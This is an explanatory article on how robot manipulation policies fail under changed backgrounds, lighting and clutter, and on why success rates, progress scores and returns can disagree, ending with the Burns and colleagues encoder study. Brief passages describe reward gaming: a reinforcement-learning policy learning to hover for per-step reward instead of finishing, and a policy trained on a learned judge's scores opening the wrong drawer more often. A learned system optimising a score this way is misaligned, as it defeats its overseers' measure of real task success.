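# How robot manipulation policies degrade when the background changes, and why success rates and task scores can disagree

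## What changes when the background changes

A robot manipulation policy is a learned function that turns camera images and readings from the robot's joints and gripper into arm movements. Such policies pick up objects, open drawers and press buttons, often after training in only a few scenes. A background shift changes the surfaces or scenery around a task, such as the wallpaper or the cloth under a can, without changing the task itself. The objects are the same, they stand where they might have stood before, and the same motion would still work. Policies can fail anyway, and since about 2020 researchers have run many experiments to measure how badly and to find out why.

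### Encoder and action head

The policy works in a loop. The camera takes an image, the policy returns an action, the arm moves, and the next image shows the result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) organise *Physical AI*, their survey of the field, around this loop because a robot's actions change the observations on which its later decisions depend. One attempt at a task, from start to stop, is called a rollout or episode.

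The policy has two parts. The visual encoder turns an image into numbers called features, which form one vector for the whole image or a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The action head turns the features and the joint readings into an action, such as a small movement of the gripper to the left. With image o, joint readings p, encoder f and head π, the action is a = π(f(o), p). The features are the head's only information about the scene, so a change on the table reaches the head only as a change in the features.

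Policies vary enormously in size. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) used a two-layer head on top of a standard image network. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, and it takes a written instruction along with the images. OpenVLA, one of the policies in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), has seven billion parameters. Another, π0.5, has a backbone of two billion parameters and a separate "action expert", which serves as the head and returns actions in chunks (batches) of ten.

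### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations. A person controls the arm, or in simulation a script that knows the exact object positions does, and the system records the image o, the joint readings p and the action a at every step. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy to predict the recorded actions by minimising the average squared error ‖a − π(f(o), p)‖². This error doesn't measure whether the can ends up in the gripper, and the average covers only recorded images.

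Reinforcement learning can train a policy without demonstrations. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, which returns a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. This takes far more training than cloning, but the policy trains in the states that its own mistakes produce, which a cloned policy never does.

Under either method, the designer must choose the encoder's starting weights and whether to train them further. The encoder can start from random weights and learn along with the head. A pretrained encoder, which has already learned from other images, can be frozen, so that its weights stay fixed while the head trains, or fine-tuned, so that it keeps learning. It can also be partly fine-tuned. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson,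 2025) includes a setting that updates only the last quarter of the encoder's layers.

### Why encoders are pretrained

When *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control* (Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) appeared, researchers often trained camera-driven policies from scratch on data from the environments where the policies would run. Robot data are expensive, and Nair and colleagues point out that even the larger robot datasets covered at most a handful of environments, but other images are plentiful. ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, has about 1.2 million pictures, and Ego4D has more than 3,500 hours of video, from over 70 locations, of people doing things such as cooking and assembling objects. Nair and colleagues pretrained their encoder on Ego4D and released it as a ready-made component for others to use in their robots.

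Researchers hoped that with a pre-trained visual encoder, a policy might need only a few demonstrations to learn a task. They also hoped the policy would be more robust, because an encoder trained on images from hundreds of kitchens should produce similar features for a mug on oak and a mug on marble. Nair and colleagues wanted features that left out whatever did not matter to manipulation, such as backgrounds, and they encouraged this by adding a penalty that pushes feature values towards zero. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider belief behind such work, that the field had lacked a very large dataset of people handling objects in varied places.

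There was always a reason to doubt it. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Attentive Feature Aggregation* that people choose these encoders because their features describe so much of a scene, but much of a scene is irrelevant to any one task. The encoders are pretrained before anyone has picked the task, and wood grain that may matter to a robot wiping tables is noise to one lifting mugs.

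### What papers call "background"

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a change as visual if it alters the images at the start of the task, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. A background shift is visual but not behavioural. A higher table is not a background shift, because the arm must stop sooner. The distinction matters in practice because, as *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes, when a policy does worse on a new kitchen countertop, the cause could be the counter's appearance or its height.

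Papers use the same name for quite different changes, even when those changes are purely visual. They usually test lighting in the same batch as surface changes, although lighting is not a surface.

| What changes | Example | Pixels around the target object |
|---|---|---|
| Distant scenery | The room behind the workbench | Usually untouched, unless a low camera lines the scenery up behind the object |
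| Wall and floor texture | Patterned paper on a partition | Mostly untouched, though the wall can end up behind an object once the arm lifts it |
| Table surface | A new cloth, a darker wood | Changed on all sides, right up to the object's outline |
| Lighting | A dimmer, coloured or relocated lamp | Changed, along with the object's own pixels and its shadow |

The last column matters most for grasping. To place the fingers, a policy has to detect where the object ends and the table begins, and a new table surface changes one side of that boundary. The camera's position also matters. Jones and colleagues mount theirs on the robot's wrist. When it points down at a table, the surface can fill most of the frame, and new wallpaper might never come into view.

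Papers that report robustness to new backgrounds may have changed different parts of the image. In Xie and colleagues' real-robot tests, the background is a transparent partition behind the workspace, and table texture is a separate factor. They cover both with the same patterned paper, so only the location of the pattern differs. Tsagkas and colleagues change the tabletop and call that the background. The taxonomy by Gao and colleagues groups surface colour with stray objects on the table, and lighting with image blur. *RoboAug* (2026) tests 170 unseen background textures, sorted by visual complexity, and tests clutter and 20 lighting settings in separate experiments.

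### From a new tablecloth to a missed grasp

Suppose a team trains a policy to pick up a can. They record fifty demonstrations on a plain white table and use behaviour cloning to train a head on a frozen encoder. Someone then lays a checked cloth on the table and places the can in a position that the demonstrations covered.

The can's pixels barely change when the cloth is added, but the features do, because they summarise the cloth as well as the can. Tsagkas and colleagues give tabletop texture as an example of what an encoder's whole-image features carry into the head, and they argue that the head overfits to it. A simplified linear head shows how this can happen. Suppose its sideways command is a = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, where z₁ follows the table's texture and z₂ follows the can's position. On the white table, z₁ has the same value c in every training image, so the demonstrations determine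 the sum w₁c + b but not w₁ and b separately. With the cloth on the table, z₁ becomes c′ and the command shifts by w₁(c′ − c), wherever the can is. Real heads are not linear, but training on one table leaves their response to texture undetermined in the same way.

If the gripper goes a centimetre too far left, the error may be harmless, because fingers that open eight centimetres leave a centimetre to spare on each side of a six-centimetre can. If the error is larger, or repeats in the same direction over several steps, the gripper ends up where no demonstrator took it, low and beside the can instead of above it. Both the tablecloth and the arm's position in the next image are then unfamiliar, and the policy has no recorded examples of how to recover from there. Its next action is likely to be worse, and the arm strays further until the fingers miss the can or knock it over.

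Errors can also compound over a task, even when the background stays the same. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound for this compounding error. If a cloned policy picks the wrong action in a share ε of steps, measured along the demonstrator's own path, and each of the task's T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then the policy's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. This is because the chance of leaving the path at some point is at most Tε, and after leaving it the policy may get every remaining step, up to T of them, wrong. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10. A new tablecloth raises the error rate while the arm is still on the demonstrator's path. If it rises to one in a hundred, the bound reaches 100, equivalent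 to getting every step of the task wrong. This is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the penalty does grow with the square of T.

The problem may be worse for robot arms, because their actions are continuous. The bound counts how often the policy exactly matches the demonstrator, which almost never happens when the policy predicts a position in millimetres. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that if the learned policy is a smooth function without randomness or memory, the error can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. It also identifies ways to avoid this, including action chunks and demonstrations that spread widely enough around the ideal path. The usual argument for chunks, as given in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution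 in Robotics* (2026), is that a policy that decides less often has fewer chances to compound its errors. The drawback is that the arm moves without fresh visual feedback until the chunk is finished.

Another remedy is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed. It runs the policy, has an expert supply the right action for the states the policy reached, adds these examples to the data and retrains. This teaches the policy to recover from bad arm positions, but it doesn't prepare it for a checked cloth unless there is one on the table during data collection. Reinforcement learning has much the same limitation, because a policy may have practised recovering from thousands of poor approaches, all over the same white table.

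### A new value or a new factor

A factor is any property of the scene that an experimenter can set separately, such as table texture or lamp brightness. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how these factors can vary between training and testing. For each factor, training can use a single value, a few, or a whole range, and the test can then use values inside or outside what training covered. The test can also combine values that each occurred in training but never together, such as a red cloth under a dim lamp.

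A test background can be "out-of-distribution", meaning outside the range of the training data, whether or not backgrounds varied during training, but the two cases differ in an important way. Suppose that training used 81 tabletops and the test uses an 82nd. The texture is new, but texture varied in training while the correct motion did not depend on it. In the toy model, z₁ now takes many values that don't help the head predict where to move, so training drives w₁ towards zero. Xie and colleagues set up their simulated scenes similarly, with 162 texture images split evenly between training and evaluation. With a single training tabletop, training does not drive w₁ towards zero, so w₁ keeps whatever value it happened to have.

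Jones and colleagues call a change at test time a hard shift when it alters something that stayed constant throughout training. In their tabletop task, the objects and their positions varied during training, with a fifth of each held back for testing, so an unseen object is a new value of a factor that already varied. The table was always the same light wood during training, so the darker wood in the test is a hard shift.

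If a policy uses a pretrained encoder, variation in texture may be new to only part of the policy. The frozen encoder may have processed a vast range of wood, cloth and marble during pretraining, while the head that uses its features was trained on only one table. Experiments are needed to find out whether the encoder's pretraining makes up for the head's limited data.

### The zero-shot test

In the standard experiment, researchers train a policy in one set of scenes and measure how well it performs there. They then fix its weights, change the table, the wall or the lamp, and test it again over the same range of object positions. Burns and colleagues use this design with a small head on a frozen encoder. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training in the changed scenes and no data from them, a condition Kirk and colleagues insist on. A policy with a memory of earlier images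 may still adjust within a single episode.

The score may be the success rate (the share of rollouts that finish the task), a progress score (credit for the stages completed) or the episode return (the sum of rewards). Researchers compare the scores before and after the change, either as a difference, called the generalisation gap, or as a ratio, called retention. Neither means much without the original score. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably show a gap of zero, because it does about as poorly before the change as after it.

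Tests normally make the change before the policy receives its first image. Two recent extensions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, also make changes during the task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) pairs shifts made before a rollout with the same kinds of shift made during it. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) includes a control experiment for camera changes that runs each case in three versions: with the original view throughout, with the new view from the start, and with a switch to the new view at a set moment. The third version replays the actions from the unchanged scene until the switch, so the arm is already partway through the task, on a path it took under familiar images, when the view changes.

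## How success rate, progress score and return are computed, and when they disagree

The choice of success rate, progress score or return can determine whether a policy looks robust in a zero-shot test, because the same rollouts can show a small drop on one measure and a large drop on another.

### Success rate

Let Yᵢ be 1 if rollout i meets the task's final condition and 0 if it doesn't. Over N rollouts, the success rate is

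p = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N.

Many tasks have several final conditions. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of industrial manipulation tasks, scores each condition 0 or 1 at the end of the rollout and multiplies the scores, so the rollout fails if any condition is unmet.

Success rate also depends on when success is checked. Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks, counts a success if the object comes within a set distance of its goal. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) gives 5 cm as an example. Under the original rule, which *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows, this can happen at any point in the episode. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) uses the same tasks but checks only the final step. A robot that pushes a can to its goal and then knocks it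 away succeeds only under the original rule. If a new tablecloth mostly causes mistakes of this kind, the success rate will drop only under the final-step rule.

On real robots, a person often decides whether a trial succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated above the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria before the test and having someone who didn't write them do the scoring.

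Even a clear success criterion does not capture how the robot completed the task. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey that 90% success with retries is not equivalent to 90% success on the first attempt.

### Progress score

For a progress score, the designer divides the task into stages and assigns points to each. Rollout i earns a score sᵢ, here scaled so that full marks are 1. The mean score is

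S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) uses this definition and computes success rate from the same scores, as the share of rollouts with full marks.

If the stages carry equal points and must happen in order, S is also the average of the stage completion rates, meaning the share of rollouts that complete each stage. The success rate p is the completion rate of the last stage, which is the lowest, so p can never exceed S. CALVIN, a benchmark that gives a robot five instructions in a row, adds the completion rates instead of averaging them. As Gao and colleagues explain, this sum is the average number of instructions that the robot completes before it fails.

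Other scores don't depend on completing stages in order. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities, measures the share of required conditions that are met, such as a cup being in the sink. If several final arrangements are acceptable, it uses the one that gives the robot the highest score.

Some progress scores are above zero even when the robot does nothing, so this baseline needs checking too. *LIBERO-Industry* has two partial scores for tasks in which the robot moves parts to a destination that may already hold others. One is the share of target parts that the robot transfers. The other is the share of all parts, old and new, that end up in the right place, which penalises the robot for disturbing the old ones. Suppose a robot must add four parts to a tray that already holds four. If it places three and knocks out two of the old ones, it scores 3/4 for transfers and 5/8 for the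 final arrangement. A robot that never moves scores 0 for transfers but 4/8 for the arrangement, because the old parts are still in place.

### How partial credit softens a drop

Suppose that every success scores exactly 1, and let q be the mean score of the failed rollouts. A share p of the rollouts score 1 and the remaining share, 1 − p, score q on average, so

S = p + (1 − p)q.

This can also be written as S = q + (1 − q)p. If a background shift lowers the success rate from p to p′ but the failed rollouts get as far as before, then q stays the same and the score falls by only (1 − q)(p − p′). The score also keeps a larger share of its old value than the success rate does. The difference in retention is

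S′/S − p′/p = q(p − p′) / (pS),

which is positive whenever q is above zero and success has fallen. The score looks more robust by arithmetic alone. If a policy's failures always come after three of four equal stages, its score cannot fall below 0.75, even if it never finishes the task again.

An example with four equal stages shows how far apart the two measures can be. Each row covers 100 rollouts.

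| Condition | What happens | Success rate | Mean score | Success retained | Score retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 succeed, 20 stop after stage three | 80% | 0.95 | – | – |
| Shift A | 20 succeed, 80 stop after stage three | 20% | 0.80 | 25% | 84% |
| Shift B | 40 succeed, 60 do nothing | 40% | 0.40 | 50% | 42% |

Shift A lowers the success rate more than shift B does, but shift B lowers the mean score more. The policy completes most of the task in nearly every trial under shift A but usually misses the last stage, whereas under shift B it either finishes the task or never gets started.

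Shift B shows that the score can also fall by a larger fraction than the success rate. This requires a steep drop in q, the average progress of failed rollouts, which falls from 0.75 to 0 under this shift. At a success rate of 40%, the score falls by the larger fraction only if q is below 0.125, or half a stage.

In these examples, the shift mainly affects one point in the task, but a shift might also make every stage a little less reliable. Gao and colleagues note that overall success depends on the chance of completing each stage once the robot has reached it, so a policy can be good at every stage and still fail often. With four stages and a 95% chance at each, 81% of rollouts succeed and the mean score is 0.88. If a new background lowers each chance to 80%, success falls to 41% and the mean score to 0.59. The success rate has dropped by 50% and the score by only 33%, even though failed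 rollouts now stop slightly earlier on average.

### Episode return and dense reward

For an episode of T steps, the return is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r_t is the reward at step t. Papers usually report the mean over many episodes. If the simulator gives a single reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, the mean return equals the success rate. Such a reward is called sparse, and it is hard to learn from, because a policy that begins with random movements may never receive it.

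A dense reward gives the robot credit for useful behaviour before the task is complete. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes how the reward in Meta-World's original pick-and-place task guides the arm to reach for the object, grasp it and carry it to the goal. A progress score is similar, but it credits each stage once, while a dense reward can credit the same stage at every time step the robot spends there.

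Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each step in which the gripper touches the object, plus 100 points for finishing the task, which ends the episode. A policy that keeps the gripper against the object for all 200 steps without finishing the task earns 200. A policy that touches the object from the start and finishes at step 60 earns 60 + 100 = 160. By finishing early, the second policy misses 140 points for contact, so the bonus would have to exceed 140 for success to earn more.

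Under this reward, a policy's mean return can rise while it gets worse at the task. For example, a policy might finish every rollout at step 60 in the original scene. If a new wall then leaves half of its rollouts stuck against the object and doesn't affect the rest, the success rate falls from 100% to 50%, but the mean return rises from 160 to 180. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on this reward might also learn to hover instead of finishing the task. A cloned policy has no such incentive, but researchers who score it by return would still give it credit for getting stuck.

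Fixed-length episodes avoid this problem if the robot keeps earning rewards at the goal. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, works roughly this way. According to *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, the suite's episodes last 1,000 steps and its rewards are close to 1 per step near the goal, so returns lie between 0 and 1,000. Ignoring rewards earned on the way, a policy that reaches the goal after 100 steps and stays there earns about 900, while one that arrives after 500 steps earns about 500, even though both succeed. In this setup, a new background could cut the return sharply just by slowing the policy down.

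Returns also lack a natural scale. *Meta-World+* compares an older and a newer dense reward for the same pick-and-place task. The older reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the newer one runs from 0 to 10. Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes the gap between two scenes but not the retention, whereas adding a constant changes the retention but not the gap. For example, if mean return falls from 100 to 50, retention is 50%. Adding one point for each step of a 100-step episode makes the returns 200 and 150, so retention rises to 75% even though the robot's movements are the same. Retention figures for returns are therefore comparable only under the same reward function, and they make little sense if returns can be negative.

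### Disagreements in robot experiments

*When Absolute State Fails* (Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that nearly matches the fixed-q arithmetic. A robot moves along rails, picks up bottles at the back of a convenience-store shelf and stands them upright. A rollout earns one point each for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, setting its base on the shelf and letting go without the bottle falling over. The test changed the robot's starting positions and introduced new types of bottle rather than changing the background, but the scoring problem is the same.

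Alvarez and colleagues' best policy, which measured its rail position relative to where each episode began, averaged 3.30 points out of 4 in familiar conditions and 2.94 in new ones. They describe this as an 11% degradation, but the success rate fell by half, from 50% to 25%. Each success scores 4 points, so the failed rollouts averaged about 2.6 points in both conditions. The policy failed more often in new conditions, but on average it got about as far before failing.

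Another of their policies, which received no reading of its rail position, had its average score rise from 2.25 to 2.56 in the new conditions while its success rate stayed at 20%, so its failed rollouts got further on average. The reported figures imply about 20 rollouts per policy in familiar conditions and 16 in new ones, too few to rule out chance as the cause of either drop. The difference between the two measures doesn't depend on sampling in the same way, because both describe the same rollouts.

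The formula no longer holds if a success can score less than full marks. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) presents a service that lets researchers test policies remotely on real robots. Its first benchmark has 30 tabletop tasks, with ten rollouts per task and up to ten points per rollout. For opening a drawer, a robot earns 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for returning to its starting position, which isn't necessary for success. It loses half a point for each retry. A robot can therefore succeed with a low score after many retries, or fail at the last required step with a high score.

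Both effects appear in the results. When Yakefu and colleagues tested the policies π0 and CogACT on the drawer task, neither ever opened the drawer, yet each scored 50 out of 100. A policy would get this score if it turned the gripper towards the handle in all ten rollouts and got no further. When the task was to shelve three books, a version of π0.5 trained for that task scored 60 with no successes, while a version of π0 trained jointly on many tasks scored 26.5 and succeeded in one rollout out of ten. A jointly trained π0.5 succeeded in 70% of its attempts to put a cup on a coaster but scored only 63, so at least one successful rollout must have received less than full marks.

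These reversals occur on individual tasks with ten rollouts each. When results are averaged over all 30 tasks, the five policies tested rank in the same order by either measure, from 43% success and 62 points at the top to 9% and 20 points at the bottom. A benchmark average can therefore hide disagreements on single tasks, which would matter to someone who wants a robot for one job.

Yakefu and colleagues also report that background changes have little effect on VLAs, and they illustrate this with predicted actions rather than a success rate, score or return. When they altered the camera images from a typical run, the predicted actions stayed largely the same. This is useful evidence about single predictions, but it can't replace a set of rollouts because it doesn't show how small errors add up once the arm moves.

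Whether a drop is reported in points or as a ratio can matter as much as whether it is measured by score or success rate. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks. A success always scores 100, and any other rollout earns either partial credit under task-specific rules or nothing, so the formula applies. Each task comes in a standard scene and in a randomised one with different table and floor materials, different lighting and added clutter. All training demonstrations come from standard scenes.

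Overall scores changed by only about three points out of 100 between the two kinds of scene, and Huang and colleagues conclude that by this measure the change matters little. But one policy, FastWAM, went from 198 successes to 67, out of 4,500 rollouts in each kind of scene. Its overall score fell from 4.5 to 1.7, a small drop in points because the score was already low. The score and the success rate largely agree here, since FastWAM kept 38% of its score and 34% of its successes. (The overall score gives extra weight to one group of tasks, so the match is only approximate.) The two percentages are close because failed rollouts earned very little. In the group of tasks that combine memory with action, no system's score exceeded its success rate by more than 1.5 points, so q was near zero and S was almost equal to p.

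The effect of randomising the scenes also depended on the kind of task. On tasks where the target is visible in the current image, the four VLAs in the study had 86% to 94% as many successes in the randomised scenes as in the standard ones. On tasks that depend on something the robot saw earlier, they had only 28% to 41% as many. Averaging over all tasks hides this difference, whether the metric is score or success rate.

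### Human preferences and learned judges

Rollouts can be graded with stage points or by asking people which of two rollouts they prefer. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) did both. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which one they preferred, and explained why.

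In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the scores. In some of these, the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. In others, the scores were equal but the evaluator still had a clear preference. For instance, two policies both finished moving a computer mouse, but one did so at the first attempt and the other seemed to drop it too early and had to pick it up again. The score reflected only the furthest progress, so the early drop did not lower it. The 11% reflects how much a single number leaves out, and it doesn't show that either judgement was wrong. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting rankings by score and by preference together.

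Human scoring is slow, but automatic scoring also has limits. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) points out that measures based on simulator readings, such as object positions, need separate rules for each task and are difficult to use on real robots. A learned model that grades a rollout from video would avoid these problems, but it can count a wrong action as progress.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of a rollout and the instruction and estimates the probability of success. This estimate serves as a graded score, much as a count of stages would. In one version of a task where the robot had to open the middle drawer, "wrong-object failures", in which it opened the upper drawer instead, averaged 0.70, while successes averaged 0.63. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, stacking the wrong cube averaged 0.67 and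 stacking the right one 0.55. However, successes scored higher in the other two stacking arrangements, and slightly higher (0.64 against 0.61) in the drawer task with a different starting policy and drawer layout.

Training a policy on a score can make wrong-object failures more common, even if the score ranks successes slightly above them. In that last drawer setup, the average score over all rollouts was 0.32, because most failures achieved little. Reinforcement learning shifts a policy towards outcomes that score above its average, and opening the wrong drawer scored well above it. When Luo and colleagues trained the policy on Robometer's scores, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-object failures. On a physical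 robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

Luo and colleagues did not test background shifts, but their result suggests a risk in using such a model to measure them. If a new tabletop led a policy to reach for the wrong object, the policy's success rate would fall, but a learned score might hardly change.

### The case for each measure

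The success rate is closest to what a user wants to know, and it doesn't require deciding how much a grasp is worth compared with a lift. It can also be sensitive. *RoboEval* (2025) argues that binary success is an incomplete measure, but finds that it separated policies better than any of its other metrics across all tasks. Part of this may be arithmetic, since the comparison divides the spread between policies by their mean, which puts any measure that gives every policy some credit at a disadvantage. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a more direct example. They reran a shirt-folding policy from the same starting arrangements after someone had reorganised the lab, and it failed in all eight rollouts, having previously succeeded in 13 of 20. The success rate alone was enough to show that something had changed, although it could not identify the cause.

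The main weakness of success rate is that it treats all failures alike. In a pancake task by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two robot arms each pick up a spatula, then one flips the pancake and the other lifts it onto a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts. It flipped the pancake in all 23 but lifted it in only five. Someone who saw only the 17% success rate might discard a policy that needs work on the lifting stage.

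A progress score is also useful when success is rare. If a policy never finishes a task in the original scene, no background can lower its success rate, but its progress score can still fall. Graded scores can also provide more statistical information per rollout, which matters when robot time is expensive. However, the number of points for each step is a matter of judgement. If RoboChallenge gave 1 point each for reaching the drawer and turning the gripper, and 7 for opening it, ten rollouts that stopped just before opening it would score 20 instead of 50. For this reason, Huang and colleagues compare systems' scores within a task but not between tasks.

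Return makes most sense for policies trained by reinforcement learning, because it measures the quantity they were trained to increase. It can register delays and clumsy movements that the other measures miss, and the simulator already computes it. But a drop in return is difficult to interpret without knowing the reward function, the episode length and the rule for ending episodes.

Success rate and progress score are most informative when reported together, as in EBench, a 2026 benchmark. If every success scores 1, the mean score of failed trials is q = (S − p)/(1 − p), where S is the mean progress score over all trials and p is the success rate. If p falls while q stays steady, the policy fails more often but gets about as far in failed trials, on average, as before. If q falls too, the policy also gets less far when it fails.

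## Fifteen frozen encoders tested under new textures, lighting and clutter

Much of the later research on encoders and changed scenes responds to an experiment by Burns and colleagues. They froze 15 pretrained encoders, trained the same kind of small head on each, and tested the resulting policies without further training in scenes with new textures, new lighting or added clutter. The paper appeared in 2023, and they presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2024. They wanted to know which encoders support robust policies, and whether anyone could identify those encoders without training a policy on each. Their only measure was the success rate.

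### The encoders

Four of the encoders came from robotics research. R3M learns from Ego4D video to produce similar features for frames that are close together in time, and to match those features to written descriptions of the action. VIP uses the same video but learns features that indicate how close a frame is to a goal image. MVP is a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of each image. Burns and colleagues tested two versions of MVP, both trained largely on pictures of people handling objects.

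Nine of the other 11 encoders were trained on ImageNet or a restyled copy of it. Some of these were ordinary classifiers, while DINO and MoCo v3 were trained without labels. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, and MoCo v3 learns to give two altered copies of one picture more similar features than two different pictures. The remaining two encoders were trained on much larger collections, CLIP on 400 million captioned images and DINOv2 on 142 million images.

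Five of the encoders are ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network, and ten are vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and pass information between them.

| Encoder | Network | Pretraining images | Random alterations during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, VIP | ResNet-50 | 4.3 million video frames | Cropping |
| MVP | Two sizes of transformer | 700,000 (small) or 4.5 million (large) | None |
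| ImageNet classifiers | ResNet-50 and transformer | 1.2 million | Cropping, flipping |
| DINO | ResNet-50 and transformer | 1.2 million | Cropping, colour changes, blur |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 and two sizes of transformer | 1.2 million | Flipping, colour changes, greyscale, blur |

### Sixty policies per encoder

The tasks come from two simulators. In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm opens a microwave, slides one cabinet door, pulls another open, turns a knob and switches on a light. In Meta-World, an arm fits a ring onto a peg, moves an object between two bins, pushes a button, opens a drawer and hammers in a nail. The position of the kitchen or the objects varies between episodes.

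For each encoder and task, Burns and colleagues trained a two-layer head by behaviour cloning on ten demonstrations. They repeated the training with three random seeds for each of two camera angles, which makes 60 policies per encoder across the ten tasks and 900 in all. They evaluated each policy once in the training scenes and ten times in changed scenes, for a total of 9,000 evaluations under shift.

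Three of the ten changes add clutter: one, three or nine household objects. The other seven alter textures or lighting. The kitchen textures follow the earlier KitchenShift benchmark, and the Meta-World textures come from the simulated scenes of Xie and colleagues. Not all of the changes are strictly background shifts, because Burns and colleagues list object textures as well as scene textures. The two are hard to separate in a kitchen, where a cabinet is part of the background unless the task is to open it.

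### Ahead in training scenes, behind in changed ones

In the training scenes, R3M and VIP clearly beat the standard ImageNet encoders. R3M had some advantage there because Burns and colleagues used the same environments, demonstrations and training procedure as its creators. In the changed scenes, the DINO transformer had a higher average success rate than R3M, VIP or MVP, and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures beat both R3M and MVP. The best robotics encoder ranked seventh out of 15. R3M and VIP started above DINO and finished below it, so DINO looks more robust whether one compares success rates in the changed scenes, the drop from the training scenes, or the ratio between the two.

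The average success rate of the smaller version of MVP fell from 39.86% in the training scenes to 6.63% in the changed ones, about a sixth of the original rate.

These averages combine textures, lighting and clutter, but DINO also beat all the robotics encoders on new textures and new lighting separately, in both simulators. The only exception was clutter in Meta-World. Burns and colleagues point out that the clutter score averages over different numbers of added objects and so favours encoders that were already strong in the training scenes. Several self-supervised transformers (trained without labels) still lost less performance than R3M and VIP as the number of objects grew.

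The results also depended on the simulator. A masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet did well in the changed Meta-World scenes but less well in the changed kitchens. If Burns and colleagues had used only Meta-World, masked autoencoding would have looked like a fairly safe choice.

The amount of pretraining data does not explain the ranking. R3M and VIP learned from more than three times as many images as DINO, and their images looked more like a robot's view of its work. DINOv2 learned from over a hundred times as many images as DINO but did worse in both training and changed scenes. Burns and colleagues put more weight on the random alterations applied during pretraining. DINO and MoCo learn to produce similar outputs for a picture before and after its colours change, which helps them handle new lighting or a recoloured wall. MVP's training included no alterations. Burns and colleagues also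 point out that an encoder trained on Stylized ImageNet, where pictures keep their shapes but take on the texture of a painting, did well in changed scenes.

Alterations can't be the whole explanation. The ImageNet classifiers were trained with only cropping and flipping, yet one of them, a transformer, beat R3M, which is a ResNet. The two cleanest comparisons are between the ResNet and transformer versions of DINO and of the ImageNet classifier, and in both the transformer did much better in changed scenes. The two architectures did about equally well with MoCo.

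Encoders that were not designed for manipulation still did better than the robotics encoders when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds in FrankaKitchen, with 25 demonstrations instead of ten. They ran this test because freezing might have put the robotics encoders at a disadvantage, if those encoders only needed a little adjustment to each task.

### Measuring where an encoder's attention falls

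Choosing an encoder by training 60 policies on each candidate is slow. Burns and colleagues found a quicker test that works on ordinary photographs and needs no robot or further training. The test applies only to transformers, and it measures how well an encoder's attention picks out objects, even though the encoder was not trained to outline them.

A transformer carries an extra summary token alongside the image patches. In each layer, the token collects information from the patches through several attention heads, and each head gives every patch a weight. The test uses the weights in the last layer:

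1. Average the summary token's weights over the heads, so that each patch has a single weight.
2. Enlarge this coarse grid of weights to the size of the photograph.
3. Apply a fixed rule that turns the weights into a mask A, the set of pixels that count as object.
4. Compare A with B, the object's true outline as a person drew it, using the Jaccard index J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
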